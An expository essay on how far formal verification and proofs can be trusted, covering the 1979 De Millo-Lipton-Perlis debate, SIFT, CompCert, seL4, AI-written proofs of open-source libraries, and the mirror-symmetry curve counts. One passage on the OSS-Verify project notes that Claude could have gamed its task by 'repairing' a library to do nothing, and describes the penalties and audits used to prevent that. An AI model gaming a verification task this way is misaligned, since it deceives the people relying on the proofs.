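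The third supporting argument is about the size of specifications. The French national railway had more than 3,000 pay rates, including different ones for going uphill and downhill, and a payroll program had to get all of them right. Joshua Turner, who worked for an insurance company, added in his letter that a specification written for a machine is itself a program, about as long as the original and as likely to contain mistakes. The authors took this further and asked why anybody would bother to write the program if specifications were more reliable. One answer is that a specification can define the result without giving a method for computing it. A specification for sorting only has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, in ascending order. This answer works less well for the railway, because the 3,000 rates have to appear in the specification too.

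Even when a specification is short, the step from what people want to a formal statement of it can't itself be formal, because their wishes start out informal. Maurer agreed. He said that one can prove program correctness, which means that the program meets its specification, but not specification correctness, which means that the specification is what the users wanted. A verified program might still send somebody a cheque for $0.00 because its specification didn't forbid it. Richard Hill, a letter writer who saw no use for proofs about programs, thought that mistakes in specifications were the expensive ones. He cited a survey in which organisations spent 17 percent of their maintenance time on emergency fixes and routine debugging and 40 percent on enhancements for users.

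De Millo and colleagues also worried about what people would do once they saw the word "VERIFIED". The designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verification, had made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected every Euclid program to be verified. De Millo and colleagues compared this to the *Titanic*. Maurer replied that the limits of a verification are explicit, since the entry assertion lists everything that must be true for the program to work. But the assertion includes only the conditions that somebody thought to write down.

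### Fetzer's argument about physical machines

The philosopher James Fetzer also attacked verification, and people often confuse his argument with the one from 1979. *Program verification* (Fetzer, 1988) distinguishes algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which are causal models of those structures. People can prove theorems about an algorithm, but a running program is part of a physical machine, and people can learn how physical things behave only from experience, which never gives certainty.

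This argument would apply to Maurer's sorting program even if every computer scientist had studied the proof, because a faulty memory chip could still scramble the numbers. The 1979 argument concerns readers, so it would apply to a long and boring program even if it ran on a perfect machine. In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, the logician Barwise (1989) reports that Fetzer thought De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had reached the right conclusion for the wrong reasons. In Fetzer's view, they had confused real proofs with the proof sketches that mathematicians publish, and the social process only helps to decide which sketches correspond to real proofs.

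*Editorial Process Verification*, an angry letter, replied that verification had never been meant to provide an absolute guarantee. But some of verification's founders had come close to promising one. Barwise quotes C. A. R. Hoare's statement that all the consequences of running a program can in principle be found from its text by deduction alone.

Barwise answers that a proof is about a mathematical model of the computer, and that people need separate evidence that the model fits the machine. The same is true whenever people apply mathematics to the world. If anything, computers are an easy case, because people built them and understand them fairly well. Fetzer was therefore right that no proof can guarantee what a machine will do, but this is no more a reason to give up verification than to stop calculating the loads on a bridge.

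### What cheap checking would change

The premise that nobody will read a verification matters much less once people trust the checker. De Millo and colleagues wrote that verifications are "worthless" unless people can read, understand and refine them. The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem counts against this, since it is 650 times as long as the proof they imagined and nobody had to read it through. Their point about understanding is stronger, and Buzzard makes a similar complaint about the Lean proof.

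Most of the 1979 argument about changing and patched-together systems concerns the amount of work involved. It shows that writing a proof about such a system and keeping it up to date was impractical at the time, not that it was impossible. By 2009 the work had become manageable enough for Asperti and colleagues to list verified compilers, including CompCert, and verified parts of operating systems. The size of specifications is also partly a matter of work, since a machine can help write a long specification, but people still have to judge whether it is the right one.

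Faster checking doesn't remove the informal step from wishes to specification or Fetzer's gap between the model and the machine, and both limit what any proof can establish. De Millo and colleagues made another objection of this kind, which got less attention than the jokes about napkins. They argued that a proof that a program meets its specification is worth having only if the two were developed independently. In practice, when a program fails, people adjust either one to fit the other. Maurer replied that the mathematical part of the work is still necessary, which is true. But if a programmer keeps weakening the specification until the verifier accepts the program, the program may still do the wrong thing even though the proof is valid.

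## Verified compilers, kernels and libraries since 1979

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis predicted that program verification would fail because nobody would read the proofs. Since then, people have verified a C compiler and an operating-system kernel, and AI has proved properties of more than a hundred widely used libraries. The three were right that hardly anyone would read the proofs. Whether they were also right that verification would fail depends on whether people had good reason to trust the software anyway.

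### SIFT, the flight computer

In the 1970s NASA was planning for airliners that a crew could not fly by hand if the flight computer failed. It wanted the chance of a failure to be no more than one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. Testing can't establish a rate that low, because the computer would fail on average only once in ten billion hours of flight. NASA therefore hired SRI International, a research institute in California, to develop tools for proving flight computers correct and to try them on a computer called SIFT (Software Implemented Fault Tolerance). SIFT had five to eight identical processors. At least three ran each task, so the others could outvote a faulty one.

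SRI described SIFT at several levels, from a short statement of what it should do down to conditions on individual procedures in its Pascal code. SRI set out to prove that each level implied the one above, and said in one publication that the proof of SIFT's fault tolerance was complete "all the way from the most abstract specification to the PASCAL program".

In July 1983 about 20 advocates and sceptics of verification met to examine this work. De Millo hosted the meeting at Georgia Tech, and Lipton attended. According to NASA's *Peer Review of a Formal Verification/Design Proof Methodology* (1985), the panel's consensus was that SRI's claims were "strongly misleading". SRI had worked on a tidied version of the Pascal code, not the program that ran on the delivered computer. It had assumed the compiler was correct and had made little progress on the assembly-language parts. It had also given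 up on proving anything about failure rates, which were the reason NASA wanted a proof.

SRI's specifications included axioms for some ordinary mathematical concepts, and three sets of these axioms were inconsistent or meant something SRI had not intended. People were supposed to be able to judge the top-level specification by reading it, but the panel needed a day and a half to understand it. One reviewer commented that SRI depended on a social process to find errors in the specification and design, which "appears not to have worked well in this case".

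This seems to support the 1979 paper, but SIFT also provided some of the evidence that the paper had asked for. SRI reported that its work had exposed four design faults and that it could not imagine a test that would have revealed them, though this was the verifiers' own testimony. The review is better evidence about which parts of a verification people need to read. In two days, the panel found bad axioms and overstated claims by studying the specifications and asking what SRI had proved. When SRI later wrote out its mathematical foundations to answer the panel's questions, it found another gap in the proof.

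### CompCert and seL4

The best-known verified systems date from the 2000s. CompCert is a compiler for C, the language of much low-level software. A faulty compiler can introduce bugs into a correct program, so anyone who proves something about C code has to trust the compiler too. Xavier Leroy's 2009 paper *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes a proof in Coq that CompCert doesn't introduce such bugs. If a C program has a well-defined meaning and CompCert succeeds in translating it, the translation behaves according to that meaning. The theorem doesn't cover programs that do something C leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array.

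Leroy had to assume that his formal descriptions of C and of the PowerPC processor were right. The proof also did not cover the front end, which reads and simplifies the program text, or the assembler and linker, which produce the final file. The project took about three person-years and came to 42,000 lines, of which roughly 14 percent were the compiler's algorithms, 10 percent defined the languages and 76 percent were proof. That is between five and six lines of proof per line of compiler. De Millo and colleagues had imagined 66, a figure Dijkstra ridiculed.

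seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the program that controls the hardware and decides what all other programs may do. (It has nothing to do with the kernel of a proof assistant.) In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced an Isabelle proof that its 8,700 lines of C behave as an abstract specification says they should. It follows that seL4 never crashes and never performs an unsafe operation, provided that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly code are correct. A follow-up project in 2013 removed most of the reliance on the compiler by proving that the machine code matched the C.

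The original proof ran to about 200,000 lines. In *Pre-QED*, Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) estimate that the kernel took about two person-years to build and 20 to verify. Nearly half of the 20 went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. Testing found 16 defects in the C code before verification began, and the proof exposed another 144.

Klein's team also reported some figures on changing verified programs, which both sides had lacked in 1979. The team took a day to design and build a new system call that combined a few existing ones, and less than a week to adjust the proof. Another change affected less than 5 percent of the code but took about a person-year to verify, or 17 percent of the original proof effort, because it invalidated properties of the kernel that much of the proof relied on. Maurer's forecast that a proof would change only somewhat more than the program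 was roughly right in the first case and too optimistic in the second. Neither case supports the fear that a one-line change would make a verification useless.

### How the verified software held up

In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah published *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, which described a good independent test of whether verification makes software more reliable. They had written Csmith, which generates random C programs. Each program avoids everything that the C standard leaves open and ends by printing a checksum of its variables, so it should print the same number whichever compiler translates it. The team compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the checksums. When one compiler's checksum differed from the rest, that compiler was usually at fault.

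Over three years, testing with Csmith led to reports of more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler tested, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. CompCert's mistranslations came from its front end, which Leroy had not verified. Csmith also exposed a gap in his description of the PowerPC, which omitted a 16-bit limit on a certain number. CompCert sometimes produced instructions that exceeded this limit, and the assembler rejected them. The proof could not have prevented this because it relied on the same description.

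Leroy then extended the proof to more of the front end. The team spent six CPU-years testing the new version and found no mistranslations. They found none in the verified optimisation steps either, although every other compiler had bugs there. CompCert optimises less aggressively than GCC or LLVM, and this simplicity may explain some of the difference. It less easily explains why CompCert's own bugs were all outside the proof.

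Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2017, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep data consistent across several machines. By testing them and reading their code, the team found 16 bugs:

- Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the operating system.
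- Three were in the specifications.
- Two were in the verification tools.

None of the bugs was in the protocols that the developers had verified, but some were serious. In Verdi, a client could slip extra commands into a request, and a crash at the wrong moment could destroy data. Chapar's data could become inconsistent if the network delivered the same packet twice, which real networks sometimes do. Losing data harms users whichever layer is at fault, so this result is less favorable to verification than the one for CompCert, though testers can use it to decide where to look for bugs.

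In 2026 somebody fuzzed a version of the compression library zlib that had a correctness proof in Lean, running it on huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it would fail (kirancodes.me, *log who watches the watchers*). Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did much of the work. According to the results quoted in jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the application code. The fuzzing found two bugs outside the proof, one in an unverified part that reads archive files and the other in Lean's runtime, the support code that compiled Lean programs depend on.

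### Claude's proofs about 123 libraries

Verification remained too expensive for almost all software until AI began to write the proofs. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal methods company. The proofs came to about 180 million lines of Rocq (Smith 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*).

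The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software. To take part, a library's developers write a fuzz harness, a short program that receives the random input and uses it to call the library. Anthropic and Theorem turned 239 of these harnesses into specifications. Lim and colleagues, who call the project OSS-Verify, describe the procedure:

1. A compiler combines the library and its harness into one program for RISC-V, a type of processor. It adds checks that make the program crash if it misuses memory or does anything undefined.
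2. Software combines this program with formal models of RISC-V and Linux, and generates a theorem that says the program never crashes.
3. Claude writes a proof of the theorem, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If Claude finds a bug, it repairs the library, and the software generates a new theorem for the repaired version.

Under the theorem, the program finishes normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, without memory errors or failed assertions, however the modelled operating system responds. This excludes a large and dangerous class of bugs, but a library that always returned the wrong answer without crashing could also satisfy the theorem. Some harnesses also check the output. For example, a harness may compress some data, decompress it and fail if the result differs from the original, in which case the theorem rules out that failure too. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для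 формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, states that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to the published standard for the format.

A typical proof was about 600,000 lines long for a program of about 18,000 instructions. The work also exposed hundreds of bugs, including some that appear only on inputs tens of megabytes long, which fuzzing would be unlikely to find. Claude could have cheated by "repairing" a library so that it did nothing. Anthropic and Theorem therefore penalised repairs, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a repair affected, and audited the repairs afterwards.

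Lim and colleagues object that developers never meant their harnesses to serve as specifications. A harness usually makes one fixed sequence of calls to the library, so the proof covers only that sequence. They illustrate this with a small library that lets a program open a stream of data, read from it and close it. The harness reads once and closes the stream, and the theorem for it is true. But a program might read 40 bytes of a 64-byte stream and then request another 40, when only 24 are left. The library compares the request with the length of the whole stream instead of with what remains, so it allows the request and reads 16 bytes past the end. The library is meant to support repeated reads, so the program is using it correctly.

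The example shows that a verified library can still have a serious bug, but it doesn't show how often this happened among the 123. Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that allow every legal sequence of calls, and have published them for 29 libraries. They haven't proved that the libraries pass, and they expect these proofs to be harder because the prover must reason about arbitrarily long sequences. Their group has worked on fuzzing for more than a decade and has its own method to promote, but the limitation they describe follows from how the theorems are made.

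AI has also proved more ambitious specifications. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports a proof about all of xv6, a small operating-system kernel, which took 102 days with AI agents. The kernel has 6,657 lines and the proof has 1.6 million, or about 240 lines of proof for each line of code, more than three times the ratio in the 1979 paper's example. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind and Google, reports proofs of security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, including that an attacker who steals the current keys can't read earlier messages.

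### What people still have to check

De Millo and colleagues called verifications worthless unless people could read and refine them. CompCert is good evidence against this. Its verified steps survived a test that every other compiler failed, and the Utah team didn't need to read the proof to run that test. The xv6 proof and the 123 libraries don't yet have a comparable record of outsiders trying to break the verified code. For now, the main reason to trust these results is that a widely used checker accepted the proofs. The checker could contain an error, but that is a very different concern from an error in any one of 180 million lines.

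The prediction was more accurate about how much work verification would take. Thirty years after the paper, verifying a kernel of 8,700 lines still took 20 person-years, and hardly any commercial software had a proof. De Millo and colleagues did not foresee that the effort required could fall sharply, but neither did most of their opponents.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were also right to worry about specifications. SIFT's reviewers found mistakes in the axioms, testing with Csmith found one in Leroy's description of the PowerPC, and Fonseca's team found three in specifications. A proof can't reveal an assumption that is false but consistent, because it relies on that assumption, though trying to write the proof sometimes does. The xv6 project found 11 bugs in the kernel and one in the formal model of the RISC-V processor, which the proof depended on.

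In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) argues that people used to rely on a social process to judge claims of verification. When researchers said that CompCert or seL4 was verified, others assumed that the theorem was worth proving, partly because the researchers' reputations depended on it. Experts had reviewed both systems at length and other researchers had built verified software on top of them, yet both systems still had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by a thousand, which no community of reviewers could keep up with. He wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and to say which properties they have proved and what they have assumed.

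OSS-Verify answers one objection from 1979, that people adjust a specification until the program satisfies it. The developers wrote the harnesses before anybody thought of proving them, and when a proof failed, Claude had to change the library. This independence is valuable, but it came from reusing weak specifications. Stronger ones usually have to be written specifically for verification, and AI may well write much of them. For Signal, a person guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and the prover agents could only work from approved versions.

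People may still have to read a lot. Signal's 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, roughly three times the length of seL4's C code. Anyone who proves something about the same type of processor can reuse the model, and each project that does so gives people another chance to find mistakes in it. Fewer people can reuse, or have a reason to read, the statement of what Signal is supposed to guarantee.

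## The physicists' curve counts that were believed before they were proved

In 1991 mathematicians had to judge a way of counting curves that came from string theory and had no proof. They relied on comparing answers, as the Utah team that wrote Csmith did with compilers. At first the physicists' count disagreed with a rigorous one, but the rigorous count turned out to be wrong because of a programming error. Mathematicians came to believe the physicists' method years before anyone could prove that it worked.

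### Counting curves on a quintic threefold

A quintic threefold is the set of solutions to an equation such as x₁⁵ + x₂⁵ + x₃⁵ + x₄⁵ + x₅⁵ = 0, in which every term has degree 5 and the five variables are complex numbers. Multiplying all five by the same number gives another solution, which geometers treat as the same point. This leaves a space with three complex dimensions, or six real ones.

The problem is to count the rational curves of each degree on it. A rational curve of degree d is one whose five coordinates can be written as polynomials of degree d in two variables, u and v. Degree 1 gives lines, degree 2 gives conics (circles, ellipses and their relatives) and degree 3 gives twisted cubics.

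Sheldon Katz, a geometer who worked on the problem, gives a simple reason to expect the number of curves to be finite. The five polynomials have 5d + 5 coefficients in total. Substituting them into the equation of the threefold produces a polynomial of degree 5d, and all 5d + 1 coefficients of that polynomial must be zero for the curve to lie on the threefold. If these conditions are independent, they leave four degrees of freedom. Replacing u and v with linear combinations of the two also has four degrees of freedom, and it changes the five polynomials without changing the curve. So there should be finitely many curves.

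This applies to a "general" threefold, whose equation has no special features. The equation above is too symmetrical, and its threefold contains infinitely many lines. Herbert Clemens conjectured that a general threefold has a finite number of rational curves in every degree. Katz reports a proof up to degree 7, and *Rational curves of degree at most 9 on a general quintic threefold* (Johnsen and Kleiman, 1995) extended it to degree 9.

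Before 1991 mathematicians had counted only the lines and the conics. Hermann Schubert found 2,875 lines in the nineteenth century, and Katz proved in 1986 that there are 609,250 conics.

### A calculation on the mirror

String theory needs six dimensions beyond the four of space and time. Physicists proposed that these form a tiny Calabi–Yau space, of which the quintic threefold is an example. In the late 1980s they noticed that two very different Calabi–Yau spaces could lead to exactly the same physics, a relationship called mirror symmetry. To find the mirror of the quintic, Brian Greene and Ronen Plesser started with the threefolds x₁⁵ + … + x₅⁵ = 5ψx₁x₂x₃x₄x₅, where ψ is a parameter. They merged the points that a group of 125 symmetries exchanges and smoothed out the resulting singularities.

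Candelas, de la Ossa and colleagues (1991), in *A Pair of Calabi-Yau Manifolds as an Exactly Soluble Superconformal Theory*, used the pair to calculate a quantity called the Yukawa coupling, which describes how strongly certain particles interact. On the quintic, the coupling is 5 plus a correction for every rational curve, because strings can wrap around the curves. (A general line meets the threefold in 5 points, which is where the 5 comes from.) Adding up the corrections would require knowing the number of curves. On the mirror, the corresponding coupling has no such corrections, and the physicists could work it out from integrals that satisfy a differential equation. They then translated the answer from ψ into q, a variable that belongs to the quintic's side, and got a series that begins

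5 + 2,875q + 4,876,875q² + …

If n_d is the number of rational curves of degree d, they argued, this series should equal

5 + Σ n_d d³ q^d / (1 − q^d),

where the sum runs over d = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Since q^d / (1 − q^d) = q^d + q^(2d) + q^(3d) + …, the lines contribute n₁(q + q² + q³ + …) and the conics contribute 8n₂(q² + q⁴ + …). Only the lines affect the coefficient of q, so n₁ = 2,875. Both affect the coefficient of q², so n₁ + 8n₂ = 4,876,875. Subtracting 2,875 leaves 4,874,000, and dividing by 8 gives n₂ = 609,250.

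Both numbers matched the known counts. The next was n₃ = 317,206,375, and the physicists' table continued to degree 10, where the number has 30 digits.

The lines contribute to the coefficient of q² because a string can wrap twice around a line. Candelas and colleagues assumed that wrapping m times around a curve of degree d contributes d³q^(md). They admitted that they had not done the calculation to justify this, and argued from the results instead. Wrapping twice around a line cannot contribute as much as a conic, they argued, because the coefficient of q² would then be 8(n₁ + n₂), which is even, and the actual coefficient is 4,876,875. Their rule also requires dividing by d³ to find each n_d, and all ten came out as whole numbers. If the coefficients had been random whole numbers, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 5 × 10¹⁹.

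In *Mirror symmetry and rational curves on quintic threefolds*, a guide for mathematicians written in July 1991, Morrison said such arguments had "a rather numerological flavor". They reminded him of "moonshine", the name John Conway and Simon Norton had given to an unexplained match between the coefficients of a well-known function and the dimensions associated with a huge symmetry group. He also knew of no proof that the coefficients in the physicists' series were whole numbers. The odds above rule out coincidence, but whole numbers can follow a hidden pattern without being counts of curves.

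### The disagreement over cubics

Physicists and mathematicians met in Berkeley in May 1991 to discuss the predictions. The calculation connected two kinds of geometry that mathematicians had studied separately for decades, and Morrison recalled in Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Explore Mirror Link Between Two Geometric Worlds* (2018) that the match "looked totally outrageous". The lines and conics were also a limited test, since the physicists could look up those counts, but nobody had published a count of the cubics, which made them a better test.

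Two Norwegian mathematicians, Geir Ellingsrud and Stein Arild Strømme, had been working on a count of the twisted cubics on the threefold. All the twisted cubics in the four-dimensional space around the threefold form a 16-dimensional space. On each of these cubics, the quintic equation becomes a polynomial of degree 15, whose 16 coefficients must all be zero if the cubic lies on the threefold. Sixteen conditions on a 16-dimensional space leave a finite number of points, and standard theory reduces counting them to an algebraic calculation. Ellingsrud and Strømme did the calculation with a computer program and got 2,682,549,425, more than eight times the physicists' number.

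Many of the mathematicians at Berkeley assumed that the physicists had made a mistake, because the physicists' method wasn't rigorous. Ellingsrud and Strømme then rechecked their own work and found an error in the program. The corrected version gave 317,206,375. Morrison's guide records both the disagreement and its resolution, in a sentence about apparent "difficulties with n₃" followed by the words "Not any more!!"

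It was reasonable to trust the rigorous method more, but Ellingsrud and Strømme's number also depended on a computer program, which could contain a bug even though the theory behind it was sound. A bug could make one number wrong without casting doubt on anything else. The physicists' number was harder to reject than it seemed, because it came from the same series as their counts of lines and conics, and nothing in the series could be adjusted to change the count of cubics alone.

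Ellingsrud and Strømme found the mistake in their calculation, so people didn't have to decide which side to believe by counting supporters. *The Number of Twisted Cubic Curves on the General Quintic Threefold* (1995) gives the corrected calculation. The topologists in De Millo and colleagues' story, by contrast, settled their dispute without finding the mistake.

By then they had reached the same number by a second method. In *Bott's formula and enumerative geometry*, Ellingsrud and Strømme (1994) replaced the calculation over the whole 16-dimensional space with a sum over the points that certain symmetries leave fixed. Their counts of the cubics on four other Calabi–Yau threefolds all matched the predictions that Anatoly Libgober and Jeremy Teitelbaum had made using mirror symmetry.

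### What mathematicians believed and what they had proved

Morrison separated the mathematics in the physicists' paper from the conjectures. The mathematical part was the series on the mirror, which he could derive in terms familiar to geometers. The conclusion that its coefficients counted curves on the quintic depended on four further assertions, which mathematicians could not prove at the time. These concerned how the quintic corresponds to its mirror, how to scale the coupling, which variable to use and how the wrapped curves contribute.

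They could not even state the general principle precisely. Morrison first formulated it as the claim that every Calabi–Yau threefold, together with some extra structure that nobody had fully defined, has a mirror. He immediately pointed out that this is false, because some threefolds are so rigid that their mirrors could not be Calabi–Yau spaces. His revised version began "To most pairs" and covered "almost all of interest in physics". Lakatos would have called this exception-barring. Morrison found the vagueness unsettling but thought the phenomenon too widespread to ignore. For example, in one survey of about 6,000 types of threefold, the two numbers that mirror symmetry exchanges were distributed almost perfectly symmetrically.

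The claim about the quintic became precise in 1994, when Maxim Kontsevich gave a mathematical definition of the curve-counting side of the equation. Until then, nobody could have written a formal proof of the physicists' formula, because it had no precise statement. Mathematicians could still believe the formula because they could test its predictions one at a time.

In their 1994 paper, Ellingsrud and Strømme were careful to say that Candelas and colleagues had "predicted" the number of curves in every degree and that they themselves had "verified" the cubic case. But others, such as Libgober and Teitelbaum, were already building on the predictions. Mathematicians therefore accepted the formula as a guide to research but not as a theorem that other proofs could cite. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn soon proposed rules for labelling speculative results of this kind.

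Geometers had some experience of correct numbers obtained by methods with poor foundations. Schubert had also calculated that 5,819,539,783,680 twisted cubics are tangent to 12 given quadric surfaces. Strømme, with Kleiman and Xambó-Descamps, derived this number rigorously about a century later in *Sketch of a verification of Schubert's number 5 819 539 783 680* (1987).

### Two proofs and a dispute

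Kontsevich counted maps from a line into the threefold rather than the curves themselves, so that the count could properly include maps that wrap twice around a line. He applied Bott's formula to these maps, a method that in principle gives the number for any degree. According to *Rational Curves on Calabi-Yau Threefolds* (2014), he confirmed the physicists' figure of 242,467,530,000 for curves of degree 4. But there are infinitely many degrees, so checking them one at a time could not prove the physicists' formula.

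Alexander Givental announced a proof for all degrees in March 1996. Bong Lian, Kefeng Liu and Shing-Tung Yau completed another in 1997 and said Givental's had gaps. In their own account, *On the Mirror Conjecture*, Lian and Liu say they spent months trying to reconstruct Givental's argument, consulted other experts, and repeatedly emailed him for details without getting enough to decide whether the proof was complete.

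Lian and Liu complain that Givental proved one proposition in a single sentence, which said that the calculation was straightforward and similar to one in a 228-page paper. They also object that one formula ignored several special cases that later steps depended on getting right. Their most serious complaint concerns the end of the argument, where Givental matched a series from the mirror with a series from the geometry of maps. He still had to get from the second series to the numbers n_d. Lian and Liu found this step only in a brief remark, and they argue that the papers it cited didn't supply what was missing.

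Givental disagreed. In a footnote that Lian and Liu quote, he counted his 1996 argument as a proof and wrote that their team had borrowed its key idea from him. They reply that the idea was older than either paper. Lian and Liu are hardly neutral, but their objections are specific enough for an expert to check. They report that two papers in 1998 filled the gaps in Givental's argument, one of them using arguments from their own proof. They also say that most people in the field now credit both teams, which seems fair. But because the repaired version of Givental's proof draws partly on theirs, the two proofs are not fully independent evidence for the result.

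The matching numbers were good evidence for the formula, but they didn't help settle this dispute, because an incomplete proof of a true formula leads to the same numbers as a complete one. Somebody had to read Givental's paper line by line to find out whether the proof was complete.

Neither proof explained why mirror symmetry exists. By 2018, mathematicians had around 400 million examples of mirror pairs, but Mark Gross, a leader in the field, told Quanta Magazine that these still gave little hint as to "why the whole story works".

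### When agreement is good evidence

The agreement on cubics was persuasive because the two methods had almost nothing in common. A wrong assumption in string theory and a bug in an algebraic geometry program could each produce a wrong number, but they were very unlikely to produce the same nine-digit one. Agreement on a yes-or-no question would have been much weaker evidence.

Ellingsrud and Strømme knew which number to aim for, so they could have stopped fixing their program once it gave that number, with other errors still in place. This is a real danger when the answer is small or the program has many adjustable parts. It is much less plausible here, since the errors would have had to cancel out exactly, both for this number and for the four other threefolds. Ellingsrud and Strømme also counted cubics on spaces of higher dimension, and Morrison confirmed that their results fitted further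 predictions from mirror symmetry. The largest number he confirmed has 27 digits.

The same episode shows that people are more likely to look for mistakes when results disagree. Ellingsrud and Strømme rechecked their program because the physicists had a different answer. Without that answer, their first number might well have entered the literature as a rigorous result. If both methods had produced the same wrong number, people would have had even less reason to look for an error.

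The physicists' series starts with 5, as it should, but Morrison warned in a footnote that this was weak evidence because people had designed the definitions to produce it. The coefficients after the 5 were a proper test.

Finally, two methods may count slightly different things. Ellingsrud and Strømme counted 3,718,024,750 elliptic curves of degree 4 on the quintic, where physicists had predicted 3,721,431,625. (Elliptic curves are the next simplest kind after rational ones.) Both figures were right, but the physicists' figure also included curves that cross themselves twice. There are 1,185 of these for each of the 2,875 lines on the threefold, which accounts for the difference of 3,406,875.

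Here the mismatch drew attention to the difference in definitions, which is easier to miss when the numbers match. The proofs establish the formula for what *Mirror symmetry* (2015) describes as "virtual" numbers of curves, which come from Kontsevich's count of maps after a standard correction for wrapping. In low degrees these are the actual numbers. But the threefold contains 17,601,000 plane curves of degree 5 that each cross themselves six times, and each crossing allows an extra way of wrapping twice around the curve. The standard correction doesn't remove these extra wrappings, so they are counted in degree 10 as if they were new curves. The last entry in the physicists' table is therefore 105,606,000 higher than the actual number of curves.

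## Jaffe and Quinn's proposal to label speculative mathematics

While geometers were still trying to prove the physicists' formula for curves, Jaffe and Quinn (1993) argued in *Theoretical Mathematics* that mathematicians should welcome speculative work, as long as its authors labelled it clearly and left a major share of the credit for whoever supplied a proof. Arthur Jaffe was a mathematical physicist at Harvard, and Frank Quinn was a topologist at Virginia Tech. The *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* published their article, and in 1994 it printed fifteen short responses and a longer essay by William Thurston. Michael Atiyah, a leading British geometer, found the article's tone too authoritarian. Benoit Mandelbrot, known for his work on fractals, accused Jaffe and Quinn of wanting a "police state".

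### Proof as the experiment of mathematics

Jaffe and Quinn described mathematical work as having two stages. In the first, which they called theoretical mathematics, people guess what is true and sketch reasons for it. In the second, rigorous mathematics, they correct the guesses and prove them. The word "theoretical" comes from physics, where different people do the guessing and the checking. That division was fairly recent in physics. Edwin Kemble, generally regarded as the first American to earn a doctorate in purely theoretical physics, still included an experimental appendix in his 1917 thesis. Mathematicians were still expected to prove their own speculations.

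In this comparison, proofs correspond to experiments. They show which guesses are reliable, and people looking for them often make unexpected discoveries. Jaffe and Quinn thought this explained why string theorists had become so interested in mathematics. Nobody could test their theories in a laboratory, so mathematicians had in effect become their experimenters. But the two groups had not agreed on any rules, and Jaffe and Quinn feared that the physicists would eventually leave and mathematicians would have to fix the problems they left behind.

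The algebraist Saunders Mac Lane thought the comparison was faulty because experiments depend on instruments and people can fudge them, whereas the proof that there are infinitely many primes "is always there". Quinn's later essay *Cultural adaptation in mathematics and physics* builds on this difference. A proof by contradiction, such as the one about √2, refutes an assumption by deriving something false from it. If the argument also relies on an unproved guess, the error may lie in the guess instead. Physicists can mix guesses with established results because they distrust long chains of reasoning and check their conclusions against data, but mathematicians who do the same may end up "proving" something false.

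### Dead areas and early claims

The article lists four harms of speculative mathematics. Speculation goes wrong without proofs to correct it, other researchers don't know which parts they can rely on, early claims of credit discourage people from finishing the work, and students imitate a style that few of them can manage.

Jaffe and Quinn said that papers in the main mathematics journals were nearly always sound, so researchers could build on them without much checking. Even a few serious errors would force everyone to spend far more time checking. Readers had already adopted crude rules of thumb, such as treating every paper by the physicist Edward Witten as speculative, which Jaffe and Quinn considered unfair to him.

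The third harm comes from the custom of giving credit for a result only once. Suppose a prominent mathematician, X, announces a theorem with an incomplete proof, and somebody else spends years completing it. If people regard the announcement as a theorem, the second person gets credit only for "filling in the details of a theorem by X", which helps a career far less than "verifying a conjecture of X". Jaffe and Quinn argued that large early claims therefore create dead areas, where nobody wants to complete the proofs or can safely build on the results.

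A premature claim had once delayed Jaffe's own research. In 1973 Roland Dobrushin and Robert Minlos announced that they had proved a widely conjectured result about phase transitions in quantum field theory. Jaffe, who was working on the same problem with James Glimm and Thomas Spencer, stopped along with his group. They resumed only after two years had passed with no sign of a proof, and eventually found two proofs of their own. Dobrushin and Minlos retracted their announcement a couple of years later. This is one participant's account, but it is the article's clearest example of such a claim holding up capable people.

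Andrei Kolmogorov's example is less convincing. In 1954 he announced two theorems about what a small disturbance does to a perfectly regular mechanical system. The first says that regular motions with suitable frequencies survive, and the second that these make up nearly all the motions if the disturbance is small enough. Jaffe and Quinn wrote that most people thought his outline was too sketchy to reconstruct a proof from, and that Vladimir Arnold and Jürgen Moser supplied complete proofs in 1959 and 1962. But Chierchia (2008), in *Kolmogorov's 1954 Paper on Nearly-Integrable Hamiltonian Systems*, closely followed Kolmogorov's outline for the first theorem and completed it with a few "straightforward" estimates. Kolmogorov's paper gave no proof of the second theorem. Chierchia and Fascitiello (2024), in *Nineteen Fifty-four*, suggest that this gap may have been Arnold's main reason for writing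 his own paper.

Kolmogorov's claim does not seem to have created a dead area. Arnold even called his paper a proof of "a theorem of A. N. Kolmogorov", the kind of description that was supposed to discourage others from working on a problem. Mathematicians now call the subject KAM theory, after Kolmogorov, Arnold and Moser.

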